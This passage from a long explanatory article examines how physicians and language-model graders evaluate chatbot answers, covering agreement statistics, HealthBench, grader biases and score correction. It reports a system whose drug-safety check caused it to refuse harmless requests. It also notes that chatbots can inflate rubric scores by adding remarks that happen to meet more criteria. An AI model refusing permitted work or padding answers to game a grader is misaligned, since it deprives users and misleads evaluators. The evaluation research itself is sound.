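| Mohsin, financial reports | Alpha, range over five models | −0.05 to 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.11 |
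| Zhang and colleagues, sexual health | Weighted kappa | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The idea that clarity is a matter of taste while content is a matter of fact fits only some of these results. It fits the first three rows, and Bologna and colleagues' physicians also agreed much better on correctness than on how well an answer communicated risks. It doesn't explain why agreement was near zero on everything in the financial study or high on everything in the sexual health study.

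Reviewers agreed more on completeness than on clarity partly because they had something specific to check completeness against. Feldman and colleagues gave them the relevant passage of guidance and a reference answer, so a reviewer who thought an answer incomplete could point to the missing recommendation. For clarity, reviewers had to judge whether an answer communicated its main point, was grammatical, stayed focused and was easy to follow. Two reviewers can fail different answers if one cares most about focus and the other about grammar. The prevalence problem is a less likely explanation, because the study's automatic grader passed most models at similar rates on completeness and clarity.

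Having a passage to check against isn't always enough. The same reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.46 on factual consistency. To apply that criterion, they first had to decide which parts of an answer related to the guidance and then whether those parts kept its intended meaning. (With 100 answers the figures are also imprecise. The confidence interval for factual consistency runs from 0.27 to 0.65, so it overlaps with the intervals for both completeness and clarity.)

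Differences in agreement between dimensions can look larger in kappa than in the scores. On Jha and colleagues' three-point scale, an expert's score differed from the average of the other experts' by 0.27 points for correctness and 0.41 for communication. Experts were within half a point of that average in 78% of cases for correctness and 72% for communication. They disagreed more about communication, but the difference was smaller than the kappas of 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for communication suggest. Jha and colleagues attribute the low kappa for communication to the subjectivity of tone and clarity, but limited variation in the scores could also have contributed.

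Several things lowered agreement between raters in the financial study. The annotators had backgrounds in engineering and language processing, not finance. Some questions, such as which business strategy would suit a company best, had no settled answer. And most average scores were close to 4, which left little variation for raters to agree on.

Mohsin also calculated alpha separately for each model, so differences between the models couldn't contribute to agreement. All five annotators gave Gemini the lowest average for conciseness and DeepSeek the highest (one had DeepSeek tied with GPT-4). Yet within each model's answers, alpha for conciseness never exceeded 0.05. The annotators evidently agreed on which models were wordy, but not on which of a model's answers were. Their averages are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging a single answer.

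In Zhang and colleagues' study, two specialists in skin and sexually transmitted diseases agreed well on all six dimensions. Their agreement was higher for avoiding judgmental language (0.89) than for accuracy (0.79), so raters can agree on tone. The rubric described every score level, gave examples of stigmatizing wording and listed reference points for each question. Each specialist also rechecked their scores against the rubric after every five questions. The study can't show how much each measure helped. The two specialists had both reviewed the questions beforehand and may have shared assumptions that a larger, more varied panel would not.

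HealthBench offers a much larger test of what makes physicians disagree. OpenAI published 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion, and at least one physician dissented in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in the verdicts, but only about 4% to 7% of the variation in where physicians disagreed.

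They attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance in the verdicts to the individual case, but they go too far in describing it all as noise in physicians' judgment. Their model has no separate term for answer quality, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between good and bad answers, about which physicians may agree perfectly.

When a question was ambiguous or lacked context, such as one about a child's fever that doesn't give the child's age, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high as for a question without uncertainty. When the uncertainty lay in medicine itself, the odds were practically unchanged (1.01 times as high). Physicians can apparently agree that a good answer should admit what medicine doesn't know, but they fill in missing details differently. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so writing clearer questions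 would remove only a small part of it.

### Two studies with unusable statistics

In *Assessing the Quality and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 Responses to Patient Questions*, Heinz, Hakam and colleagues (2025) had two orthopaedic surgeons rate 20 answers about keyhole hip surgery from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, completeness and relevance. The surgeons gave 152 fives, eight fours and nothing lower. The ICC was practically zero for accuracy, clarity and completeness. It could not be calculated for relevance because every score was a 5.

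Heinz and colleagues published every rating, so readers can check the other statistics. The surgeons gave the same accuracy score to 19 of the 20 answers, which is 95% agreement (the paper prints 90%). One surgeon gave every answer a 5, so chance agreement is also 95% and kappa is zero. For the completeness scores, observed and chance agreement are both 70%, so kappa is again zero.

The paper attributes the low ICC to the uniformly high scores and concludes that the surgeons largely agreed. They did agree that the answers were good, but all eight times one surgeon gave a 4, the other gave a 5. The ratings therefore provide no evidence that the surgeons could agree on which answers were weaker. Randolph's kappa wouldn't settle the matter. It is 0.63 if chance ratings are spread over all five points of the scale, but 0.40 if they are spread over only the two points the surgeons used. A better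 remedy is to include some answers with known faults, so that the raters have differences in quality to detect.

The other study's problem was a calculation error. In *Artificial intelligence as a surgical advisor before a DIEP breast reconstruction*, Tabrisi, Zdolsek and colleagues (2026) had eight plastic surgeons compare three chatbots' answers to 40 patient questions. The paper reports a kappa of −73.428 for which answer was most correct and easiest to understand, −22.342 for which belonged in a patient brochure, and −6.125 for which was least helpful or potentially problematic.

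Kappa can't fall below −1. It is lowest when two raters never agree, so that Po is 0 and Pe is at most 0.5, which gives −0.5 / 0.5 = −1. Cohen's kappa also applies only to two raters, and this study had eight surgeons. They formed 28 pairs, so the team could have averaged 28 Cohen's kappas or used Fleiss' kappa. It is unclear what they calculated instead. An estimated ICC for averaged scores has no lower limit, so they may have reported a similar statistic under the wrong name.

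The mistake matters because Tabrisi and colleagues draw conclusions from these values. They read the negative ones as disagreement and take a kappa of 0.963 for accuracy as a sign that experts judge correctness consistently. The 0.963 comes from the same analysis as the impossible values, so it isn't evidence of agreement either, even though it looks plausible. The paper's summary includes it, rounded, but leaves out the impossible values. Only a recalculation from the individual ratings could show how well the surgeons agreed.

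### What to do when raters disagree

The easiest way to improve low agreement is usually to define the dimension better, as with the narrower safety criterion for the social needs chatbot. Haider and colleagues, whose physicians had an ICC below 0.40 for relevance and consistency, propose detailed rubrics with clinical examples, more training, and rating one dimension at a time. A dimension may also need different test material. In the counselling study, experts hardly agreed (0.03) on how well the counsellor dealt with a client's resistance to change, but the simulated clients had shown almost no resistance.

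Researchers who need one score per answer can adjudicate disagreements between raters. Haider and colleagues counted a response as correct if at least two of three physicians said it was. With three raters and two options, there is always a majority. The rule affected only five of their 250 responses. A majority vote is less suitable for rare dangers, because two physicians who overlook a wrong dose would outvote the one who notices it. For such errors, it is safer to recheck an answer if even one rater objects.

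Researchers can correct for a rater who is simply stricter than the others. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, one of the four raters gave an average score of 2.47, while the others averaged 2.09 to 2.21. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between this rater and the others, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three. Using the median of the four scores instead of the mean kept this rater's higher scores from pulling up the results. Zhang and colleagues included the rater as a separate term in their statistical model to adjust each chatbot's estimated scores for differences in strictness.

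A many-facet Rasch model goes further and estimates everyone's strictness together with the quality of the answers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale. The model predicts how likely a rater is to give a score of c + 1 instead of c:

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the rater's strictness, δ the difficulty of scoring well on the dimension, and τ the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. Suppose the right-hand side is 1 for an average rater deciding between a 3 and a 4. The odds of a 4 are then about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. For a rater whose strictness is one unit higher, the right-hand side is 0, so a 3 and a 4 are equally likely. Once the model has estimated ρ for each rater, a 3 from the strict rater indicates a better summary than a 3 from the average one.

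*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) also recommends such models when the raters are language models. But the equation gives each rater a single level of strictness for all answers and dimensions, so it can't correct for a physician who is strict about missing warnings and lenient about everything else. It would also do little for HealthBench, where general strictness explains only a small part of the verdicts.

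Raters sometimes disagree because they hold different opinions, and corrections should not remove that disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to mental health questions on eight dimensions. They used a shared rubric, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) was only between 0.087 and 0.295, and one dimension had an alpha of −0.203. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where consistency matters most, and least about attention deficit disorder.

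The psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A constant difference in strictness can produce a low ICC and even a negative alpha, so the statistics alone don't prove that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle. The interviews are better evidence, because each psychiatrist explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third emphasized culture. A reply that firmly directs a suicidal user to a crisis line might please the first and worry the second, who may fear the user will end the conversation.

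Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores produces a compromise that none of the three psychiatrists would defend. Because the study had only three raters, it shows that such conflicts exist but not how common they are. When they occur, researchers can publish each rater's scores and reasons so that a developer can choose an approach openly.

High agreement doesn't show that raters are right. The surgeons in Vollmer and colleagues' study rated a second set of answers with an ICC of 0.965. The researchers had removed all citations from these answers to hide which models had access to the guideline, but the surgeons could still tell in 98.5% of cases. One system's average accuracy score also rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second. Vollmer and colleagues suspect that the surgeons expected better answers from models with the guideline and scored them accordingly.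 If all three surgeons shared that expectation, their agreement would stay as high as before or even rise. Researchers can test whether raters are right by mixing in answers with planted errors and counting how many errors the raters catch.

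## Language models as graders in place of experts

Expert ratings are hard to collect in large numbers. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, recruited ten physicians to judge five answers to each of 3,800 medical questions. Nine of them rated the answers to 1,000 questions each, but most answers still received only two or three ratings. The researchers then had nine language models grade all 19,000 answers. A developer can rerun a model grader (often called an LLM judge) after every change to a chatbot, but few physicians would agree to grade answers that often.

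### How a grader works

A model grader is usually an ordinary language model with written instructions. It receives the question, the answer and often something to judge the answer against, such as a reference answer or a rubric. It returns a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.

HealthBench sends its grader the conversation, the answer and one criterion per request. The grader returns "met" or "not met", and a program then adds up the points. Grading sea ice answer C against the six-line rubric this way would take six requests. Philipp and colleagues instead put all five answers to a question into one request. They told the grader to act as a medical expert, judge each answer independently, and choose correct, incorrect or abstain. In pairwise comparisons, some graders favour an answer because of its position, so researchers randomize the order or run each comparison in both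 orders.

Graders don't always give the same verdict twice. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) regraded answers against the same criteria, and 7.3% of the verdicts changed.

### Validating a grader against experts

To validate a grader, researchers have experts judge a sample of the same answers and calculate percent agreement, kappa or macro-F1. Macro-F1 starts from precision and recall for each possible verdict. For "met", precision (P) is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the experts share, and recall (R) is the share of the experts' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. F1 combines the two:

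F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Suppose experts consider 90 of 100 criteria met, and a useless grader answers "met" every time. It agrees with the experts on 90% of the criteria, and its F1 for "met" is 0.95. But its F1 for "not met" is 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

Experts disagree with each other, so a grader's agreement with experts should be compared with their agreement among themselves. On the 200 questions that all ten German physicians judged, Philipp and colleagues compared each grader with the majority of the physicians. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694. This was slightly below the average of 0.709 they found when they compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa between two physicians was only 0.612, but that figure isn't comparable with the grader's, because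 a majority is less erratic than a single physician.

Gemini 3 Flash came close to a typical physician by this standard, with overlapping confidence intervals. GPT-5.4 Mini, which scored 0.616, would have looked as good as a physician under the first comparison but not the second. The weakest grader scored 0.327. The questions came from fill-in-the-blank flashcards for medical students, so most answers were short and factual, which should make them easier to grade than advice to a patient.

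Hisada and colleagues worked with longer answers. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to the Japanese health system, and pairs of physicians judged whether answers met the criteria. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.756. A review group settled the disagreements to produce final labels. Nine grader settings scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on balanced F1 against those labels.

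All nine graders scored higher than the figure for two physicians, but these numbers aren't directly comparable either. When two physicians disagreed on a yes-or-no verdict, the final label had to match one of them, so on average a physician matched about 88% of the final labels (the 75.6% on which the two agreed, plus half of the rest). The best grader's kappa of 0.70 corresponds to roughly 85%. The 88% somewhat overstates the physicians' performance because their own verdicts helped set the labels, so we can say at most that the best graders performed about as well as one physician. The best grader was Qwen3.8-27B without extended reasoning, a fairly small open model, and the much stronger GPT-6.1-Sol came last.

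### A rubric instead of intelligence

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, suggests that such results occur because a grader needs little ability of its own if it has a good rubric. Lin used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects including Chinese, English, chemistry and civics. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the published exam papers once and extracted the questions, along with any official answers and marking criteria.

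Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort each, which produced six answer sheets. Lin added a sheet with the official answers and a blank one. Each model then graded all eight sheets three times at each effort level, giving 24 × 8 × 6 × 3 = 3,456 grades.

The empty sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. Among the answers written by models, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between graders accounted for 0.2%. The rest came from graders scoring particular answers differently. Luna's average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 when it wrote its answers with high instead of low effort, while raising a grader's effort changed the scores it gave by at most 0.006. More expensive graders gave almost the same scores as cheaper ones, and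 a panel of six was no more reliable on average than a panel of two.

The 95.6% is a little less impressive than it sounds because it includes differences between questions. If all the models solve one question and fail another, any competent grader will notice, and the difference counts as variance between answers.

Lin then had the graders mark 12 of the questions again with parts of the rubric missing:

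| What the grader received | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer (where published) and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well lowered the ICC from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4 percentage points. Graders with low reasoning effort now also differed more from the original scores than those with high effort, which had not been the case before. On a mathematics question and one civics question, the graders still separated good answers from bad ones, presumably because they could work out the solution themselves. On questions where they needed the key to check the answers, the differences between the writers shrank to about a third of their previous size.

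The study had no human raters, so it shows that the graders agreed with each other and with the official answers, but not whether an examiner would agree with them. Most of the questions also have an official answer, including nine of the 12 in the second experiment. The essays are closer to what people ask chatbots for, but the graders found almost no difference between them. The six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of each other, whether the graders had a rubric with 26 levels or no rubric. Only human markers could settle whether the essays were equally good or the graders were unable to tell them apart.

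A grader that follows its answer key also repeats the key's mistakes, as it would if the key to the sea ice question were the government page's "no". Hisada and colleagues found a real case in a conversation about acute chest pain. A criterion translated from the original HealthBench required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. 48 of the same answers met the criterion after it was adapted to require Japan's number, 119. Across the whole benchmark, the translated and adapted criteria ranked 18 models in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.817), so a developer who looked only at the ranking would not have noticed such errors.

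### Grading without an answer key

Many specialist fields have no official answer to give the grader. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two chatbot answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 compared the same pairs without a reference answer, as did laypeople recruited online.

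| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with laypeople | 80% | 80% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with experts by four percentage points and reduced its agreement with laypeople to 76%. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the grader shares laypeople's preferences because developers train chatbots mostly on laypeople's choices. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

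The explanations show where the experts and GPT-4 disagreed. The experts rejected answers with harmful advice, such as one that played down the risks of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes, while GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, but the experts often preferred short answers in plain words. One psychologist praised an answer for being brief because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and more information could cause needless worry.

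Graders newer than GPT-4 also have trouble when they aren't told what an answer should contain. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models, including GPT-5 Mini, judge whether answers to patients' questions were complete. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one (0.5 if the grader is guessing).

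Language model graders detected incomplete answers with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, on 540 answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health that clinicians had checked for harmful omissions. Having a model write a checklist for each question first didn't help. The AUC reached 0.66 at best on answers from HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 had applied physicians' criteria to produce the reference labels. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers with these graders, clinicians would have to reread at least 90% of all answers.

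Even when a grader and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. For one answer, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the grader wanted warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who acted on the grader's explanation would have left out the warning the clinician asked for.

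### When the rubric or the grader changes

A validation result applies only to the rubric, the task and the grader that researchers tested. In the pilot study with three-part questions and incomplete reference material, Mohammadi checked the grader by labelling three samples of 30 parts by hand, without seeing its verdicts. In the first sample, the grader agreed with Mohammadi on 28 of the 30 parts, for a kappa of 0.89. Both disagreements concerned correct answers with an added unsupported claim, which the rubric had no category for.

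Mohammadi added a new category, and in the next sample agreement fell from 28 parts to 18 and kappa fell to 0.45. The new category had made the task harder, because deciding whether an answer slightly exaggerates its source is much harder than seeing whether it addresses part of a question. Of the 12 disagreements, five were Mohammadi's own errors, three were clear errors by the grader, and four were borderline. Clearer rules raised kappa to 0.52, or to 0.61 with a stronger grader. The exact figures mean little because the samples are small and the only labeller also wrote the rubric, but the drop in agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

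Replacing the grader can also change the result of a comparison. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, its own answers handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than those of Llama 3.1 8B. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same answers, there was no detectable difference between the two models. Mohammadi recommends repeating the hand check after every change of rubric or grader.

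Results from general tests of graders don't reliably predict how well a grader will do on other tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 graders on three sets of answers with known verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a set labelled by human preference and 20th on one labelled by objective correctness.

They also warn against relying on percent agreement. On the preference set, the best grader matched people's choices 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. Part of that gap probably comes from comparisons that people called a tie. The percentage excludes them, while the size of the gap suggests that kappa includes them.

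### Preference for length, position and family

Early model graders favoured long answers, which is why AlpacaEval needed a length adjustment. Norman and colleagues found little of this preference in newer graders. Across the 21 they tested, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011, although they tried only one set of grading instructions.

Position was a bigger problem for some graders. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. It was highly consistent when it repeated a comparison, so repeating comparisons in the same order would not have exposed the bias.

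Lin's results show that a grader can seem to reward length when it doesn't. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the grader. But Sonnet and Luna both had average scores of about 0.87, although Sonnet's answers were about 520 characters long and Luna's about 230. At high effort, Luna scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Sonnet. This is probably because answers that cover more of the required points are both longer and better, while a wordier style earns no extra points. A chatbot can still gain points with any grader by adding remarks that happen to meet more criteria.

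The evidence on whether graders favour their own answers is mixed. Philipp and colleagues compared each grader's verdicts with those of graders from other model families on the same answers. Four of five graders passed their own answers more often than the graders from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, passed its own answers about 4 points less often. Five of six graders also judged answers from a related model more generously.

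These differences may have causes other than favouritism. The calculation doesn't correct for a grader's general leniency, so a grader that was lenient with everyone would also seem to favour itself. A model may also pass its own wrong answer because it has learned the same error, which would distort the scores just as much. In Lin's study, where graders usually had the official answer, each grader family scored the two writer families within about one percentage point of each other. This suggests that giving graders the official answer may help, but Lin tested only one writer model per family. Where possible, developers can avoid the problem by using a grader from a family they aren't testing.

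### Correcting scores with a small expert sample

A grader that makes errors can still give a usable average if experts have judged a small sample of the answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate two rates from such a sample. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If p is the grader's pass rate over all the answers, the corrected score is:

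θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct answers (a sensitivity of 0.9) and fails 70% of incorrect ones (a specificity of 0.7). A chatbot that is right 60% of the time gets a pass rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66%. One that is right 80% of the time gets 78%. The grader overrates the weaker chatbot and underrates the stronger one, shrinking the gap between them from 20 points to 12. Correcting the weaker chatbot's pass rate for the grader's errors gives (0.66 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 60%.

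Prediction-powered inference is simpler. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, it takes the grader's pass rate over all the answers and subtracts the grader's average error on the sample that experts also graded. If the grader passes 65% of the sample and the experts pass 59%, the average error is 6 points, so an overall pass rate of 66% becomes 60%.

The variance formulas in the two papers show how much a grader adds. The following margins of error apply to a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, with 200 answers judged by experts and a practically unlimited number judged by the grader:

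| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Both 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' 200 verdicts alone | ±7 points | ±7 points |
| Lee and colleagues' formula | ±8 points | ±3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6 points | ±3 points |

Averaging the experts' 200 verdicts alone would work about as well as combining them with the weaker grader's. Combining them with the stronger grader's would be about as informative as having 400 expert verdicts and no grader.

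Lee and colleagues' formula still works when the expert sample has a different share of correct answers from the full set, as long as the grader's two rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate in that case. Most versions of it also assume that earlier verdicts don't affect which answers researchers have judged next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), so a team that sends its experts only the disputed cases needs a modified method. Both methods treat the experts' verdicts as the truth. They correct only the average, so they don't fix individual errors, such as a patient's answer that the grader wrongly passed.

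### Which dimensions a grader can take over

Feldman and colleagues offer the most direct comparison between dimensions. Their grader, GPT-OSS-120B, worked from the same guidance and reference answers as the two human reviewers. The table gives kappa for the 100 answers:

| Criterion | The two reviewers | Grader and reviewer 1 | Grader and reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (adds nothing to the guidance) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
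| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency (keeps its meaning) | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

A language model can grade completeness in place of experts if experts have written down what a good answer should contain. Its agreement with the reviewers was lower than the reviewers' agreement with each other, but still useful (macro-F1 of 0.78 to 0.79). DeLucia and colleagues' results suggest that language models grade little better than guessing when they have no such list or reference answer.

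How accurately a language model grades depends on the kind of mistake. Language models can compare a short answer with a key, and they are fairly good at detecting claims that a source doesn't contain. They are much worse at detecting when an answer distorts its source. The macro-F1 of 0.53 to 0.59 for factual consistency was barely better than chance, and Mohammadi's grader had similar trouble with exaggerations. Experts should therefore check any answer in which a changed qualifier or dose could do harm.

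Evaluators can't rely on a language model grader to flag difficult cases. The German physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with their median rate rising from 2.7% on the easiest to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine model graders abstained in at most 0.5% of cases, and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

Clarity is a poor candidate for grading by a language model because the reviewers themselves didn't agree on it. The grader's agreement of 0.61 with one reviewer shows only that it applied a standard similar to that reviewer's. Conciseness is also a poor candidate, because when Ghafari and colleagues asked a GPT model to rate it directly, the model did no better than chance.

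Language model graders can help compare the depth of two reports, as in CompareDR, but they still miss many changes in quality. Lin's essays are also a reason not to trust small differences. Language models shouldn't be used to judge usefulness at all, because they can only guess whether an answer will help its reader.

When a developer has many systems to compare, Szymanski and colleagues suggest using language model graders to eliminate the worst ones early and having experts evaluate the few that remain. The differences among those are smaller, so a grader's errors are more likely to change the result.

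## What studies in medicine, science, finance and law have found

Most of the studies described so far come from medicine, where a poor answer can do harm. Other specialist fields have fewer and smaller studies, but these show which of the standards used in medicine are shared by experts elsewhere.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a layperson or health professional. Each ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build it, and it has 48,562 different criteria. Language models generated some of the conversations, and people looking for chatbots' weaknesses produced others.

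Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe its structure. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes: emergencies, missing information, differences between health systems, tasks with health data, adapting to the user's expertise, uncertainty, and the right level of detail. Each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions, which HealthBench calls axes:

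- Accuracy covers whether the content is correct and admits uncertainty where the evidence is unclear.
- Completeness covers whether the answer includes the essential information, such as risks and next steps.
- Context awareness covers whether the answer suits the user's role, region and earlier messages, and whether the model asks for missing details.
- Communication quality covers structure, clarity and suitable vocabulary.
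- Instruction following covers whether the answer has the requested format and content.

Conciseness is part of the theme on level of detail, which covers replies that are too long or too short.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In one conversation, a health worker reports that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. Ravichandran and colleagues show how an answer from DR. INFO, their company's clinical assistant, scored:

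| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | no |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | yes |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | no |

The answer scores −3 out of 25 points, although it contains useful treatment advice. The first two criteria overlap, which Akyürek and colleagues advise against, but together they distinguish between a call for help at the start, one further down, and none at all. If the rest of the answer stayed the same, a call for help at the start would raise the score to 17/25 (0.68), and one further down would raise it to 7/25 (0.28).

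General criteria leave more to the grader's judgment. In another example, a 50-year-old man has a blood pressure of 142/89. DR. INFO's answer calls this slightly elevated and recommends changes to prevent hypertension. The answer received full marks for factual correctness, safety and completeness, although an upper reading of 140 is usually the threshold for hypertension, once repeated measurements confirm it. A criterion written for this question that included the threshold would probably have exposed the mistake.

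DR. INFO scored 0.68 on HealthBench Hard, compared with a published score of 0.46 for GPT-5. Completeness was its weakest dimension (0.58) and communication its strongest (0.75). The company that makes DR. INFO ran the test, and the two scores may also not be comparable. The scoring code published by Ravichandran and colleagues raises each negative score to zero before averaging, while OpenAI's procedure averages first and raises the result to zero only if it is negative. The difference could be considerable on HealthBench Hard, because its questions were chosen for being ones that models do badly on.

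Good exam results don't guarantee a good score on HealthBench. In tests by KMed-31B's developers, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 71.3% of difficult multiple-choice medical exam questions correctly, more than any other model. But on HealthBench Hard it scored 23.1 without a length adjustment, slightly below the much smaller model on which KMed-31B is based.

### Physicians and models on HealthBench Professional

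HealthBench Professional covers only questions from clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe how OpenAI narrowed 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot down to 525. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, these fall into three areas: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. In about a third of them, doctors were trying to expose a model's weaknesses. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

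OpenAI also had physicians write answers, with unlimited time and access to the internet. The table combines the first published scores, from April 2026, with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* from September:

| Source of the answers | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 | April |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | April |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | September |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 | September |
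| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | September |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | April |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | September |

The September scores include the length adjustment described earlier. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and substituted an answer from Opus 5 whenever Fable 5.1 refused, so Fable 5.1's score partly reflects Opus 5's answers. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found a sampling error of about two points for a single score, so the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Fable models could easily be due to chance.

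The physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't show that every model in the table gives better medical advice than a doctor. A rubric counts the listed points an answer contains, and a physician writing three sentences to a colleague may leave out points the colleague already knows. Similarly, Bologna and colleagues found that raters considered physicians' answers less correct than the models' only when they judged the answers whole. However, many of the conversations come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in models, which should put the models at a disadvantage.

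The low human score also makes it hard to tell how much room for improvement is left on HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra solves 98% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics with definite answers. On HealthBench Professional, an answer that met every criterion might be longer than any clinician would want to read, so a score of 63.4 may leave less room for useful improvement than the comparison suggests.

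How the test is run can affect the score as much as which model is tested. In 115 of the 525 conversations (22%), the user asks a follow-up question, such as a request for a table of foods after a question about a diet. A widely used testing program passes only the last message to the model. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave their system, MDIA, the whole conversation, its score rose from 61.0 to 66.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. Nearly all of the gain came from conversations with follow-ups, so their scores must have risen by about 23 points on average. OpenAI hasn't documented whether it gave ChatGPT for Clinicians the whole conversation or only the last message.

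The average score also hides differences between specialties. An early version of MDIA scored 74 on kidney disease and 24 on eye disease, though these figures are rough because there were only about 20 to 25 conversations per specialty on average. Of the points the system missed by omitting required content, 94% required specialist knowledge.

Too much caution also lowers a system's score. MDIA checks whether a drug is dangerous for the patient, for instance when someone with a fever wants loperamide for diarrhoea. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco applied this check to every kind of task, the score on a sample of 50 conversations fell by 13.8 points because the system began to refuse harmless requests that merely mentioned drugs. In one of these, the user wanted help talking to a colleague who believes that vaccines cause autism.

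HealthBench Professional covers only part of a clinician's work. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, classifies it as a test of professional reasoning and uses separate tests for tasks such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment.

### What Google's AI Overviews leave out

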